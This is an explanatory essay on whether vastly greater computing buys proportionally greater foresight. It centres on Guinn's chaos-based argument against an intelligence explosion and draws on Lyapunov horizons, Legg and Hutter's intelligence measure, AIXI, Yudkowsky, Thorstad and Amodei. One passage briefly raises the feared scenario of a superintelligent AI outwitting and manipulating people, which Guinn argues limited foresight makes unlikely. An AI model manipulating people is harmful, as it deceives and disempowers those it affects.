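# Does exponentially greater cognitive capacity buy proportionally greater foresight?

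## What does the argument claim?

Some writers argue that even a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would see only a little further ahead than people do, because the future is so hard to predict. They think the point of intelligence is to predict what will happen and plan around it, so they doubt that such a system's power over the world would grow along with its intellect. They are a smaller group than the people who hope for or fear superintelligence, most of whom expect that it would. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (Guinn, 2020), a six-page conference paper by the computer scientist Curry Guinn, is the clearest statement of the argument.

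Guinn was writing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called this event the Singularity and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His reason for expecting a runaway was partly about foresight. Animals adapt roughly at the speed of natural selection, whereas humans can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would leave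 the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), predicted that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the machines they have made.

### Guinn's argument, step by step

Guinn does not dispute that computers will become vastly more powerful. He disputes what the extra power would buy. Put in order, his reasoning runs like this:

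1. The purpose of cognition is to predict the future and to make plans based on those predictions. One agent is more intelligent than another if it predicts better, anticipates better how its own actions would change things, and is likelier to pick the actions that lead to its goals.
2. Computing power will go on growing exponentially. (Guinn grants his opponents Moore's law, the observation that computer capacity doubles every year and a half to two years, though he allows that the doubling may slow.)
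3. Much of the natural and social world follows chaotic equations. In a chaotic system, an exponential gain in the accuracy with which a forecaster knows the present gives only a linear gain in how far ahead the forecast holds.
4. Even without chaos, the possible futures multiply with every step that a planner looks ahead. Exponentially more searching therefore gives only modestly better plans.
5. Deep neural networks, the technology behind most recent successes in AI, offer no way out, because their performance levels off as they get more training, more data or more layers.
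6. So machines with vastly more cognitive capacity than people would be only modestly better than people at predicting, planning and acting to control the future.

For the third step Guinn offers calculations on two chaotic systems, and for the fourth an experiment with a chess program.

His wording of the conclusion varies quite a bit. In the abstract, he says the machines' actual capabilities may be "minimally, if at all" greater than those of humans today. Later he says the machines are "modestly better" at predicting and planning, which is a weaker claim and the one he mostly relies on. He makes his most sweeping claim in the closing lines, where he says it may be theoretically impossible for anyone, however smart, to accurately predict events on the human scale more than a few minutes, hours or days ahead.

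If autonomous machines can see only slightly further than their makers, Guinn thinks they are unlikely to outwit and manipulate people, a danger the philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about. He adds that people could build non-autonomous machines as tools to match wits with the autonomous ones. He still expects harm from superintelligent machines, because he thinks even slightly better machines will take many people's jobs.

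### A determined world and a predictable one

Step 3 can look odd at first because, if fixed laws govern the world, a good enough mind ought to be able to work out what comes next, and a much better mind ought to get much further. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave this intuition its classic form in 1814, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing in it at one instant, and that could analyze all of this. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers called this ideal calculator Laplace's demon.

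Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this calculator. People had come closest to it in astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut then worked out how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and after immense calculations he predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace said that a single molecule of air follows a path just as regular as a planet's, and that the only difference is human ignorance. Nobody can predict where the molecule will be in an hour. His essay then presents probability as the way to reason under such partial ignorance.

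The comet and the molecule show why philosophers distinguish determinism from predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a deterministic world as one in which, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. That definition doesn't mention a forecaster, whereas predictability depends on a particular forecaster's instruments and time to think. For finite agents, according to the encyclopedia, the two are "simply not logically connected at all". A deterministic system can be unpredictable to every forecaster inside the world. Nor does predictability require determinism. A large lump of radioactive material decays at a steady, well-known rate, even though on the usual reading of quantum physics nothing fixes when any one atom decays.

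Guinn argues mainly about a deterministic world, where his claim is harder to defend. For most of the paper he supposes that subatomic randomness may average out at everyday scales, and he adds only at the end that chaos could magnify it.

Chaos is behaviour under fixed laws in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), chaotic behaviour is always deterministic, meaning that the same starting state always leads to the same history, even though the word suggests lawlessness in ordinary speech. The entry illustrates exponential growth with pennies on a checkerboard. If you put one penny on the first square, two on the second, three on the third and so on, the sixty-fourth square holds 64 pennies. If you instead multiply the pile by about 2.7 at each square, the last square holds more than a thousand trillion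 trillion. An error in a chaotic forecast also grows exponentially, at least until it is about as large as the system's whole range of behaviour and can grow no further.

Once that happens the forecast is worthless, meaning that it is no more accurate than a baseline. A baseline is a forecast that needs no insight, such as the historical average for the date or the event's usual frequency (its base rate). The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays more accurate than the baseline. A weather forecast for tomorrow easily beats the average temperature for the time of year, but a forecast for one particular afternoon next summer will not. Guinn gives a mathematical example of a baseline. The chaotic quantity in one of his calculations always lies between −2 and 2, so anyone can predict that much with certainty, and measuring the starting value more finely barely improves this prediction.

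A made-up case shows how exponential effort can produce linear gains in foresight. Suppose errors in some system grow tenfold every day, and a forecaster can measure the present accurately enough to predict ten days ahead. She then buys instruments that are a thousand times more accurate. Her initial error is now a thousand times smaller, but it grows back to its old size in three days (ten times ten times ten), so her horizon is thirteen days. Instruments a billion times more accurate than the first set would extend it to nineteen.

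### Data, model and computing

The forecaster in that example improved only in how accurately she measured the present. Guinn states his conclusion in terms of "cognitive capacity" and "knowledge", which include more than accurate measurement.

Laplace's sentence contains three separate powers. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) names each one. Observational omniscience is knowing the system's true present state. Dynamical omniscience is knowing the true rule by which one state turns into the next. Computational omniscience is being able to work out arbitrarily fast what that rule implies for any starting state and any later time. More simply, these are data, model and computing. The blog post *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) likewise reduces prediction to "laws, data and compute".

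A forecaster can be short of any one of them while having plenty of the others:

- With poor data, the forecaster suffers from initial-condition error, the gap between the true present state and the measured one.
- With a poor model, there is model error, the gap between how the world changes and how the forecaster's model has it changing.
- With too little computing, the forecaster may hold everything that the answer depends on and still not reach it in time. Chess players are in this position. They can see the whole board and they know all the rules, but nobody can follow every line of play to the end.

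Frigg and colleagues give Laplace's demon two apprentices. The Senior Apprentice has a perfect model but noisy observations, while the Freshman has noisy observations and an imperfect model. Both can already compute without limit, so a faster computer would not improve their predictions.

Guinn's paper switches between the three. In his chaos calculations, the equation is known exactly and computing is unlimited, and he improves the accuracy of the first measurement, which is data. In the chess experiment, the rules and the position are fully known, and he increases the number of board positions the program examines, which is computing. The passage on neural networks covers training time, the amount of data and the number of layers, so it involves all three at once. He nevertheless sums up the chaos calculations as showing that more computational power will not improve predictions beyond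 a modest window, although he varied the accuracy of measurement in them.

The measure of foresight also changes between examples. In the chaos calculations it is a length of time, in chess it is how often a deeper search selects a different move, and for neural networks it is performance on whatever task the network is learning.

### Three shapes of return

The remaining question is how the forecaster's horizon depends on her input, meaning whichever of the three resources she is adding. The table starts from her ten-day horizon and gives the new horizon under three assumptions. In the logarithmic column, each tenfold increase in input adds one day, as in the example above. In the saturating column, the horizon has a ceiling of eleven days, and each tenfold increase closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap.

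| Input multiplied by | Proportional | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 10 | 100 days | 11 days | 10.9 days |
| 1,000 | 10,000 days (27 years) | 13 days | 10.999 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 billion days (27 million years) | 19 days | just under 11 days |

So a thousandfold increase in input may multiply output a thousandfold, add three units, or add almost nothing. After the first tenfold increase, the last two columns differ by only a tenth of a day, so someone who had seen only that much of the record would struggle to tell them apart.

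Believers in an intelligence explosion tend to assume something like the first column. In an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil writes the assumption out as a pair of equations. The speed of computation, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, which together give dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

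The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), so knowledge grows exponentially with time. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended a related "proportionality thesis", on which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad (2024) attacks the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He points out that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become some 33 million times more intelligent. He holds that exponential growth in computing capacity has led at best to linear growth in performance.

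Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence will keep growing at an explosive rate. Guinn could accept Kurzweil's equations as they stand, but he disputes the next step, from knowledge to foresight. He claims that foresight grows logarithmically with knowledge, so each time knowledge is multiplied by the same factor, foresight increases by the same fixed amount. This is what he means by "linear" growth, not that foresight rises in proportion to knowledge. In places he goes further and claims that improvement eventually stops. For example, he says that a neural network typically stops improving however much more data it receives, and that local weather forecasts will stay capped at 15 to 16 days whatever anyone measures.

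## Is foresight what gives one mind an advantage over another?

Guinn starts from the premise that cognition exists to predict the future and plan around it. If foresight is what makes one mind better than another, a limit on foresight is a limit on intelligence in general. But if a more capable mind also gains in other ways, the limits Guinn describes apply to only part of its advantage.

He bases the premise on animal cognition. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, he writes that cognition helps an animal survive by helping it interpret what it perceives, which he takes to mean mainly using perceptions and concepts to predict. He quotes a 2015 work by Hummel, who describes cognition as mainly advance preparation: choosing a goal, setting up for the task and getting ready for the events that should trigger a response.

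In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik had similarly proposed that an organism may carry in its head a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It can then try out several actions on the model, pick the best one and prepare for a situation before it arises. For example, a person can predict that stepping in front of a bus would injure them without having to do it.

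This is a plausible account of what thinking is for, but this kind of preparation doesn't have to extend far into the future. A goalkeeper who is set for a shot is better placed than one who isn't, even though neither knows when the shot will come. Guinn's own definition also includes choosing actions well, but his chaos calculations test only forecasting.

### Scoring a mind by what it achieves

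The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), doesn't mention foresight. Legg and Hutter found that psychologists' definitions of intelligence shared an individual dealing with an environment, a goal to succeed at, and situations the individual could not fully anticipate. They condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

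To turn the sentence into mathematics, they let the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ.

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in every environment that a computer could simulate, with the weight halved for every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth, so an agent can't score well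 unless it copes with simple environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward so far would score higher.

Foresight often earns reward, though. In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down on the next turn for a larger one. An agent that considers only the next reward always rests, while one that considers the next two always climbs and, with the paper's numbers, collects more than five times as much in total. Considering the next hundred rewards would not increase that total, because the agent would still climb every time.

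They also describe the opposite case, an environment so complex that the agent is unlikely to predict anything it sees, but in which every action earns the maximum reward. The unpredictable part has nothing to do with the goal. Real tasks are often partly like this. A surgeon, for example, can operate without knowing what the stock market will do in the meantime.

Another of Legg and Hutter's examples fits Guinn's view better. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?" Each yes wins the note, so any intelligent player is saying yes by the thirteenth round, when the man shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, which is why they count expected reward rather than actual success. A genius and a fairly bright child would be shot in the same round, because neither had any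 evidence about the gun.

### Prediction and planning in an ideal agent

AIXI, a purely theoretical agent, has the highest possible score on this measure. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, designed it by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts how a sequence will continue when the rule behind it is unknown, but it doesn't cover actions. Sequential decision theory finds the best actions, but only for an agent that already knows the probabilities. Hutter describes the difference between prediction and action in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*: "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it."

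On each turn, AIXI does the following:

1. It takes every environment that is consistent with its history so far and gives the simpler ones more weight.
2. For each action open to it, it works out which observations and rewards might follow and how likely they are, then what it would do next, and so on through all its remaining turns.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

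*The New AI* calls the planning part an "expectimax" computation because it alternates between averaging over what the environment might do and taking the maximum over the agent's replies.

Prediction and planning are separate parts of AIXI, and both serve reward. The predictor alone would forecast events as well as anything could, but it would not act on its forecasts. Legg and Hutter criticize a rival intelligence test because its problems don't respond to the agent. They write that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

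AIXI supports Guinn in that an ideal mind does turn out to consist of predicting and planning, but it doesn't support measuring such a mind by how far ahead it can see. No computer, however fast, can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, so nobody can build it. Hutter also describes AIXItl, a reduced version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to a certain length, and each bit added to that limit doubles its computing time. Guinn relies on the same exponential pattern, but here the extra computation allows more complex programs rather than prediction further ahead.

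### What else processing buys

Extra processing has uses besides forecasting. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists the advantages that digital minds gain over biological ones as computers improve. Digital minds can read several books in seconds, think faster or along more lines at once, hold far more in working memory, and move to better hardware. They can also copy themselves along with everything they have learned, and the copies can pool their experience. None of these advantages by itself extends how far ahead a mind can forecast.

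An AI's greatest advantage may be that it can be copied. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. After six years at that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000. They acknowledge that more advanced systems might need much more computing, which would offset some of the saving. But even if no system ever became more far-sighted than today's, people could run many more of them.

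Mathematics and software benefit most clearly, because people can check the results almost at once. Genewein and colleagues include two examples from 2026 in a long list, without examining either. By its own account, OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AI systems also translated Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. A Lean check confirms that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is important. Neither task required predicting events in the world. If a proof fails the check or a program fails its tests, the system can try again the same day, and more processing allows more tries.

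A defender of Guinn's premise can answer that all of this is prediction too. A programmer who writes a line of code is predicting what the computer will do when it runs. A mathematician who writes down a step expects it to survive checking. An engineer who draws a part is predicting how it will behave under load. These predictions cover seconds or hours instead of weeks.

That answer saves the definition but seriously weakens Guinn's argument. If predictions over a few seconds count in full, a mind can become vastly better at predicting by making more short predictions and getting more of them right, while its forecast horizon stays the same. Chaos then stops mattering for a large class of valuable work, because errors have no time to grow. "Prediction" also becomes so broad that it includes any successful action, and Guinn can no longer infer a small advantage from a short horizon by definition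 alone.

His argument about multiplying options would still apply. Possible proofs branch at every step, as chess positions do, so finding a longer proof may take exponentially more searching even when checking it is easy. His case is also stronger where results take years to arrive, as when testing whether a drug prevents dementia or whether a constitution will last.

### Proportional to what?

Asking whether foresight grows in proportion to cognitive capacity assumes that there is a scale for each, and the answer can depend on which scale is chosen. The forecaster from the previous section, whose errors grow tenfold every day, extended her horizon from ten days to thirteen, or by 30 percent, when she bought instruments a thousand times more accurate. But the error in her forecast for the tenth day, which had been large enough to make the forecast useless, fell to a thousandth of its previous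 size. Measured by accuracy at a fixed date, her foresight improved in exact proportion to the accuracy of her instruments.

Measuring by goals achieved would give a third answer. A farmer who needs twelve days' warning to bring in a harvest would go from having no useful forecast to having one every time, while one who needs twenty days' warning would gain nothing.

Intelligence is also hard to measure. Legg and Hutter point out that an IQ score only places a person relative to a group, with the average set at 100, so an IQ of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of an average person. They wanted an absolute measure because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. But their scale has a maximum, because no agent can score higher than AIXI. If an agent scores a hundredth as much as AIXI, no other agent can score more than a hundred times as high as it does. Any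 curve drawn on that scale must therefore flatten eventually, whatever the agent goes on to achieve. Nobody knows how humans would score, but Legg and Hutter suspect that they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

Researchers also disagree about the weights. The complexity of an environment depends on which "reference machine" runs the programs that describe it, and Legg and Hutter concede that switching machines can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines are simple. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) treats the problem as much more serious and quotes an earlier finding that it "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence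 and performance in decisions, but rejects the weights' basis in Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

Guinn runs into the same problem with chess. If one player beats another every time, he asks, is that player twice as good, or a hundred times, or a million? He doesn't apply the question to his own conclusion, though "modestly better" needs a scale as much as "billions of times smarter" does. Thorstad does demand a scale from believers in an intelligence explosion, arguing that anyone who claims computers have become millions of times more intelligent should say what kind of intelligence this is and why having so much of it should bring extraordinary powers.

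### The dispute over returns to intelligence

Several writers have tried to work out what extra intelligence is worth without first settling on a unit. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centers on "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind uses some of its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms, which lets it do more thinking. Yudkowsky asks whether each round of reinvestment yields more than the last.

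Yudkowsky, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on a number k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. With k below 1 the reaction would have died out. It was in fact 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. He sketches three possibilities for AI in the same terms:

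- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most interesting problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work w returns only log(w). Suppose w is a million and the logarithm is to base 10. The first round returns 6, and reinvesting those 6 units raises the return to about 6.000003.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI systems join an economy that already grows exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually.
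- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and a system that can improve its own hardware and software leaves people behind quickly.

The fizzle starts from the same assumption as Guinn's argument. Yudkowsky offers human evolution as evidence against it. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each substantial gain in cognitive performance. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. Even if it is right, it is about the effort needed to produce better minds and doesn't show how far ahead those minds can see. *Homo sapiens*, for example, presumably couldn't predict next month's weather any better than *Homo erectus* could.

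Thorstad thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He considers sustained explosive growth so unusual that claims of it need unusually strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have picked the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Growth also stops when it reaches physical limits, such as the heat a chip can tolerate. He also cites a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

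He is persuasive about the danger of extending a curve indefinitely, but his evidence that returns are small is harder to interpret. He cites linear gains in performance from a survey of five fields, including protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Again, whether a linear gain is small depends on the units. If the number of protein structures a program can solve rises by the same amount every year, biologists may value the later ones as much as the earlier ones, or much more.

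Inputs can also grow fast enough to make up for poor returns. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. While it lasted, that growth would add the same amount of capability every year if returns were logarithmic, and would increase capability tenfold a year if they were proportional. They don't claim to know which is closer to the truth, but they think recent test results suggest that capabilities have lately grown faster than linearly over time.

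Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, changes the question in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way a very intelligent system may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He lists five things that it could be short of or run up against:

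- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people reply at their own pace;
- data, which particle physicists lack however clever they are;
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos;
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

He agrees with Guinn almost completely about chaos. Even an incredibly powerful AI, he writes, could in general predict a chaotic system "only marginally further ahead" than people and computers can today. But he doesn't conclude that such an AI would be only marginally more capable. He thinks a relatively small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make them ten or more times as often. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make these discoveries, often long after they first became possible. Biologists had known since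 the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is suggestive at best, because the tenfold figure is a guess by someone whose company sells AI, and we can't tell from a few famous delays how many more discoveries a cleverer researcher could already make.

Amodei also expects most of the limits he describes to weaken over time, because an intelligent system can work on reducing them, for instance by helping to build a bigger particle accelerator. He still thinks they will restrict the system's overall effect. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts this and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks.

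He thinks the great discoveries in biology get around complexity by giving researchers direct control over small parts of a living system. A biologist with CRISPR can change one gene and watch what happens, although nobody can forecast everything the cell will do.

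## How far ahead could a perfect reasoner see in a deterministic world?

In a deterministic world, Laplace's calculator, which knows the present exactly, could predict any distance ahead. Real forecasters always measure the present with some error, and in a chaotic world that error limits how far ahead they can predict, even with a perfect model and flawless computing.

### The logarithmic law

Picture a chaotic system and a forecaster's simulation of it. The simulation follows exactly the right rule but starts from a slightly wrong measurement. Call the gap between the two at the start δ. The gap grows exponentially, so after a time t it is

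gap = δ × e^(λt),

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow in that system. The forecast stays useful until the gap reaches ε, the largest error the forecaster can put up with. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to ε and solving for T gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(ε/δ).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of e.

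*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula and credits the idea of a "horizon of predictability" to the mathematician James Lighthill. When Lighthill introduced the idea in 1986, he apologised for "having misled the general educated public" about the determinism of systems that obey Newton's laws.

λ is a property of the system, so thinking harder can't lower it. A forecaster can extend the horizon only by measuring better, which reduces δ, or by accepting a rougher answer, which raises ε. The horizon grows with the logarithm of ε/δ, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy adds the same amount, ln 10, or about 2.3, Lyapunov times.

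Angelidis and colleagues also mention a convention that forecasts of a chaotic system mean little beyond two or three Lyapunov times. This rule of thumb applies to ordinary measurements. An error grows about 7-fold in two Lyapunov times and 20-fold in three, so the rule fits a forecaster whose initial error is between a twentieth and a seventh of the largest error she can tolerate. If her initial error were a ten-billionth of that limit, her forecast would stay within it for 23 Lyapunov times.

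In the formula, λ is an average over a long stretch of the system's history, so a particular forecast may do better or worse than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes that the gap stays small compared with the system's whole range, and that all small errors grow at the same rate, however small they are. In some systems, perhaps including the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, and then even the logarithmic gain can run out.

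### Guinn's two calculations

Guinn's first example in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* uses one of the simplest chaotic rules, in which each value of x is the square of the previous value, minus 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the sequence runs −1.65, 0.82, −1.22 and so on, and never repeats. Guinn treats x as an object's position in metres and each step as one second.

The sensitivity comes from the squaring, which multiplies a small error in the forecaster's x by about twice the size of x. The error more than triples when x is −1.65, grows by about two-thirds when x is 0.82, and shrinks when x is near zero. Over many steps, the growth outweighs the shrinkage.

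Guinn ran the sequence from exactly 0.5 and again from a start off by one ångström (10^(−10) metres, roughly the width of an atom), then looked for the step at which the prediction was wrong by more than 50 percent. This took 49 steps with a starting error of one ångström and 74 with an error a million times smaller. Six more digits of accuracy therefore added 25 steps, or about 4.2 per digit. Each digit adds (ln 10)/λ steps, so the exponent λ must be about 0.55, which means that errors grow by about 74 percent per step on average.

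A straight line fits any two results, so a third is a better test. Guinn also tried an error of about 10^(−35) metres, roughly the Planck length, below which he says no measurement is possible. That is 25 digits finer than an ångström. By this law, the horizon is 49 plus 25 times 4.17, or about 153 steps. That is 3.1 times the first horizon, close to the 3.14 times Guinn reports.

It fits the first result less well. If the tolerable error is about a metre, ten digits should last 42 steps instead of 49, so errors along this path must grow more slowly than average at first.

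The figure of 3.14 also depends on the precision Guinn chose as a starting point. Better measurement adds steps to the horizon, and the same addition is a larger proportional gain when the horizon is short. A forecaster who measures to the millimetre has seven fewer digits of precision than one who measures to the ångström, and by the same arithmetic her horizon would be roughly 20 steps. Measuring to the Planck length would extend it nearly eightfold.

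His second example is a three-body problem, in which three bodies move under one another's gravity. The horizon was 1,865 seconds for an error of one ångström and 10,394 seconds for an error of 10^(−35) metres. That is 5.6 times as far, a gain of about 341 seconds for each extra digit of precision. At that rate, five or six digits add another 1,865 seconds, so the multiplier is larger here mainly because the horizon at one ångström was so short.

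These are sound calculations, and they support what Guinn says about measurement.

### What more computing buys

Neither calculation tests Guinn's conclusion about computing power. To do that, we need to hold the measurement fixed and vary the computing.

Suppose the forecaster knows the starting value exactly because it is defined as 0.5. She has no measurement error, but she still has to do the arithmetic. Each squaring doubles the number of decimal places, so −1.65 has two, the next value has four and the one after that has eight. By step 49 the exact answer has more than 500 trillion decimal places. A practical computer would round the numbers instead of keeping every digit, and each rounding adds a small error that grows as a measurement error would. Ordinary computer numbers hold about 16 digits, which is enough for roughly 70 steps of Guinn's map.

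The forecaster can see further ahead by keeping more digits. Spandl (2010), in *Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval*, studied rules of this type, which repeatedly update a single number within fixed limits. He proved that, in the long run, any algorithm that guarantees a given accuracy must carry at least λ/ln 2 extra binary digits (bits) per step. He also gave an algorithm that needs no more than this, provided that the path meets a technical condition. For Guinn's map, the figure is 0.55/0.69, or about 0.8 bits per step. A forecast of 1,000 steps would need about 800 bits (240 decimal digits), plus a few more for the accuracy of the final answer.

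A careless method can need far more precision. Spandl tested several methods on the logistic map, a close relative of Guinn's map in which the next x is μx(1 − x) and μ is a fixed number. He ran the map for 2,000 steps at each of 800 values of μ. At some values the sequence settles to a single number, so errors shrink, but one standard way of tracking errors still lost precision at every step, while Spandl's own method did not.

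Angelidis and colleagues measured the horizon directly for the logistic map with μ equal to 4, where errors double at each step on average. For comparison, they computed the true sequence by using a simpler rule that a computer can follow without error, then converting the results. With 500 digits, the ordinary calculation stayed within 0.01 of the true sequence for 1,656 steps. With 4,500 digits, nine times as many, it did so for 14,950 steps, about nine times as long.

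The computation needed to handle those digits grows fairly slowly with the horizon. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes about n² single-digit multiplications. A forecast of N steps needs about N multiplications of numbers whose length is proportional to N, so the total work grows as N³. Doubling the horizon therefore takes eight times the work, and a computer a billion times faster could forecast a thousand times further ahead. Making the initial measurements a billion times more accurate would add only about 38 steps.

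The timings that Angelidis and colleagues report are better still. They ran 10,000 steps at different levels of precision, and going from 1,000 digits to 10,000 made the run about 24 times slower. Their figures don't support their description of this growth as exponential. The time slightly more than doubled between 1,000 and 2,000 digits, and if it had kept growing by that factor with every further thousand, the 10,000-digit run would have taken more than a thousand times as long as the 1,000-digit one. A horizon ten times longer needs ten times the steps as well as ten times the digits, so computing it would take around 240 times as long.

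Other researchers have done the same for the Lorenz equations, a chaotic model of convection with three variables. *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation* (2013) describes a reliable run of 10,000 time units, about 500 times longer than a standard method stays reliable with ordinary computer numbers. The run used 4,180 digits and 1,200 processors of a Chinese supercomputer. An earlier run had reached 1,000 units with 800 digits. According to *A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos* (2023), the 10,000-unit run took 220.9 hours. The computed path is correct for the equations and the exact starting values the researchers entered. It would not help forecast a real convecting fluid, because nobody could measure one to 4,180 digits.

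So the logarithmic limit is a limit on measurement. A forecaster who is short of data is therefore worse off than Guinn says, because once her arithmetic is more accurate than her measurements, a faster computer doesn't help her see further ahead. But if the starting state is known exactly, as it is in mathematics or inside a piece of software, chaos doesn't limit her to logarithmic gains from computing.

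Guinn's argument depends on chaos turning exponential growth in computing into linear growth in foresight. That would follow if measurements became more accurate at the same rate as computers became faster, but Moore's law describes computer chips, and thermometers and telescopes don't improve at that rate. A more intelligent system could design better instruments or work out the present state more precisely from many rough measurements, but its foresight would still grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy it gained. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make the narrower and correct claim that reducing the initial uncertainty brings only logarithmic returns.

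### From less than a nanosecond to millions of years

Guinn supports his claim about the natural and social world with a list of chaotic systems. It includes the three-body problem, double pendulums, weather, irregular heartbeats, population dynamics and stock-market models. But knowing that a system is chaotic tells us little until we know its Lyapunov time. Typical values differ by a factor of more than a trillion trillion:

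| System | Lyapunov time | Extra horizon per decimal digit |
|---|---|---|
| A cubic centimetre of argon gas at room temperature | 0.037 nanoseconds | 0.085 nanoseconds |
| Chaotic oscillations in a fluid | 2 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Guinn's three bodies | about 2.5 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| Chaotic chemical oscillations | 5.4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| The tumbling of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn | 36 days | 83 days |
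| The orbit of the asteroid 36 Atalante | 4,000 years | 9,200 years |
| The solar system | 5 million years | 11.5 million years |
| Pluto's orbit | 20 million years | 46 million years |

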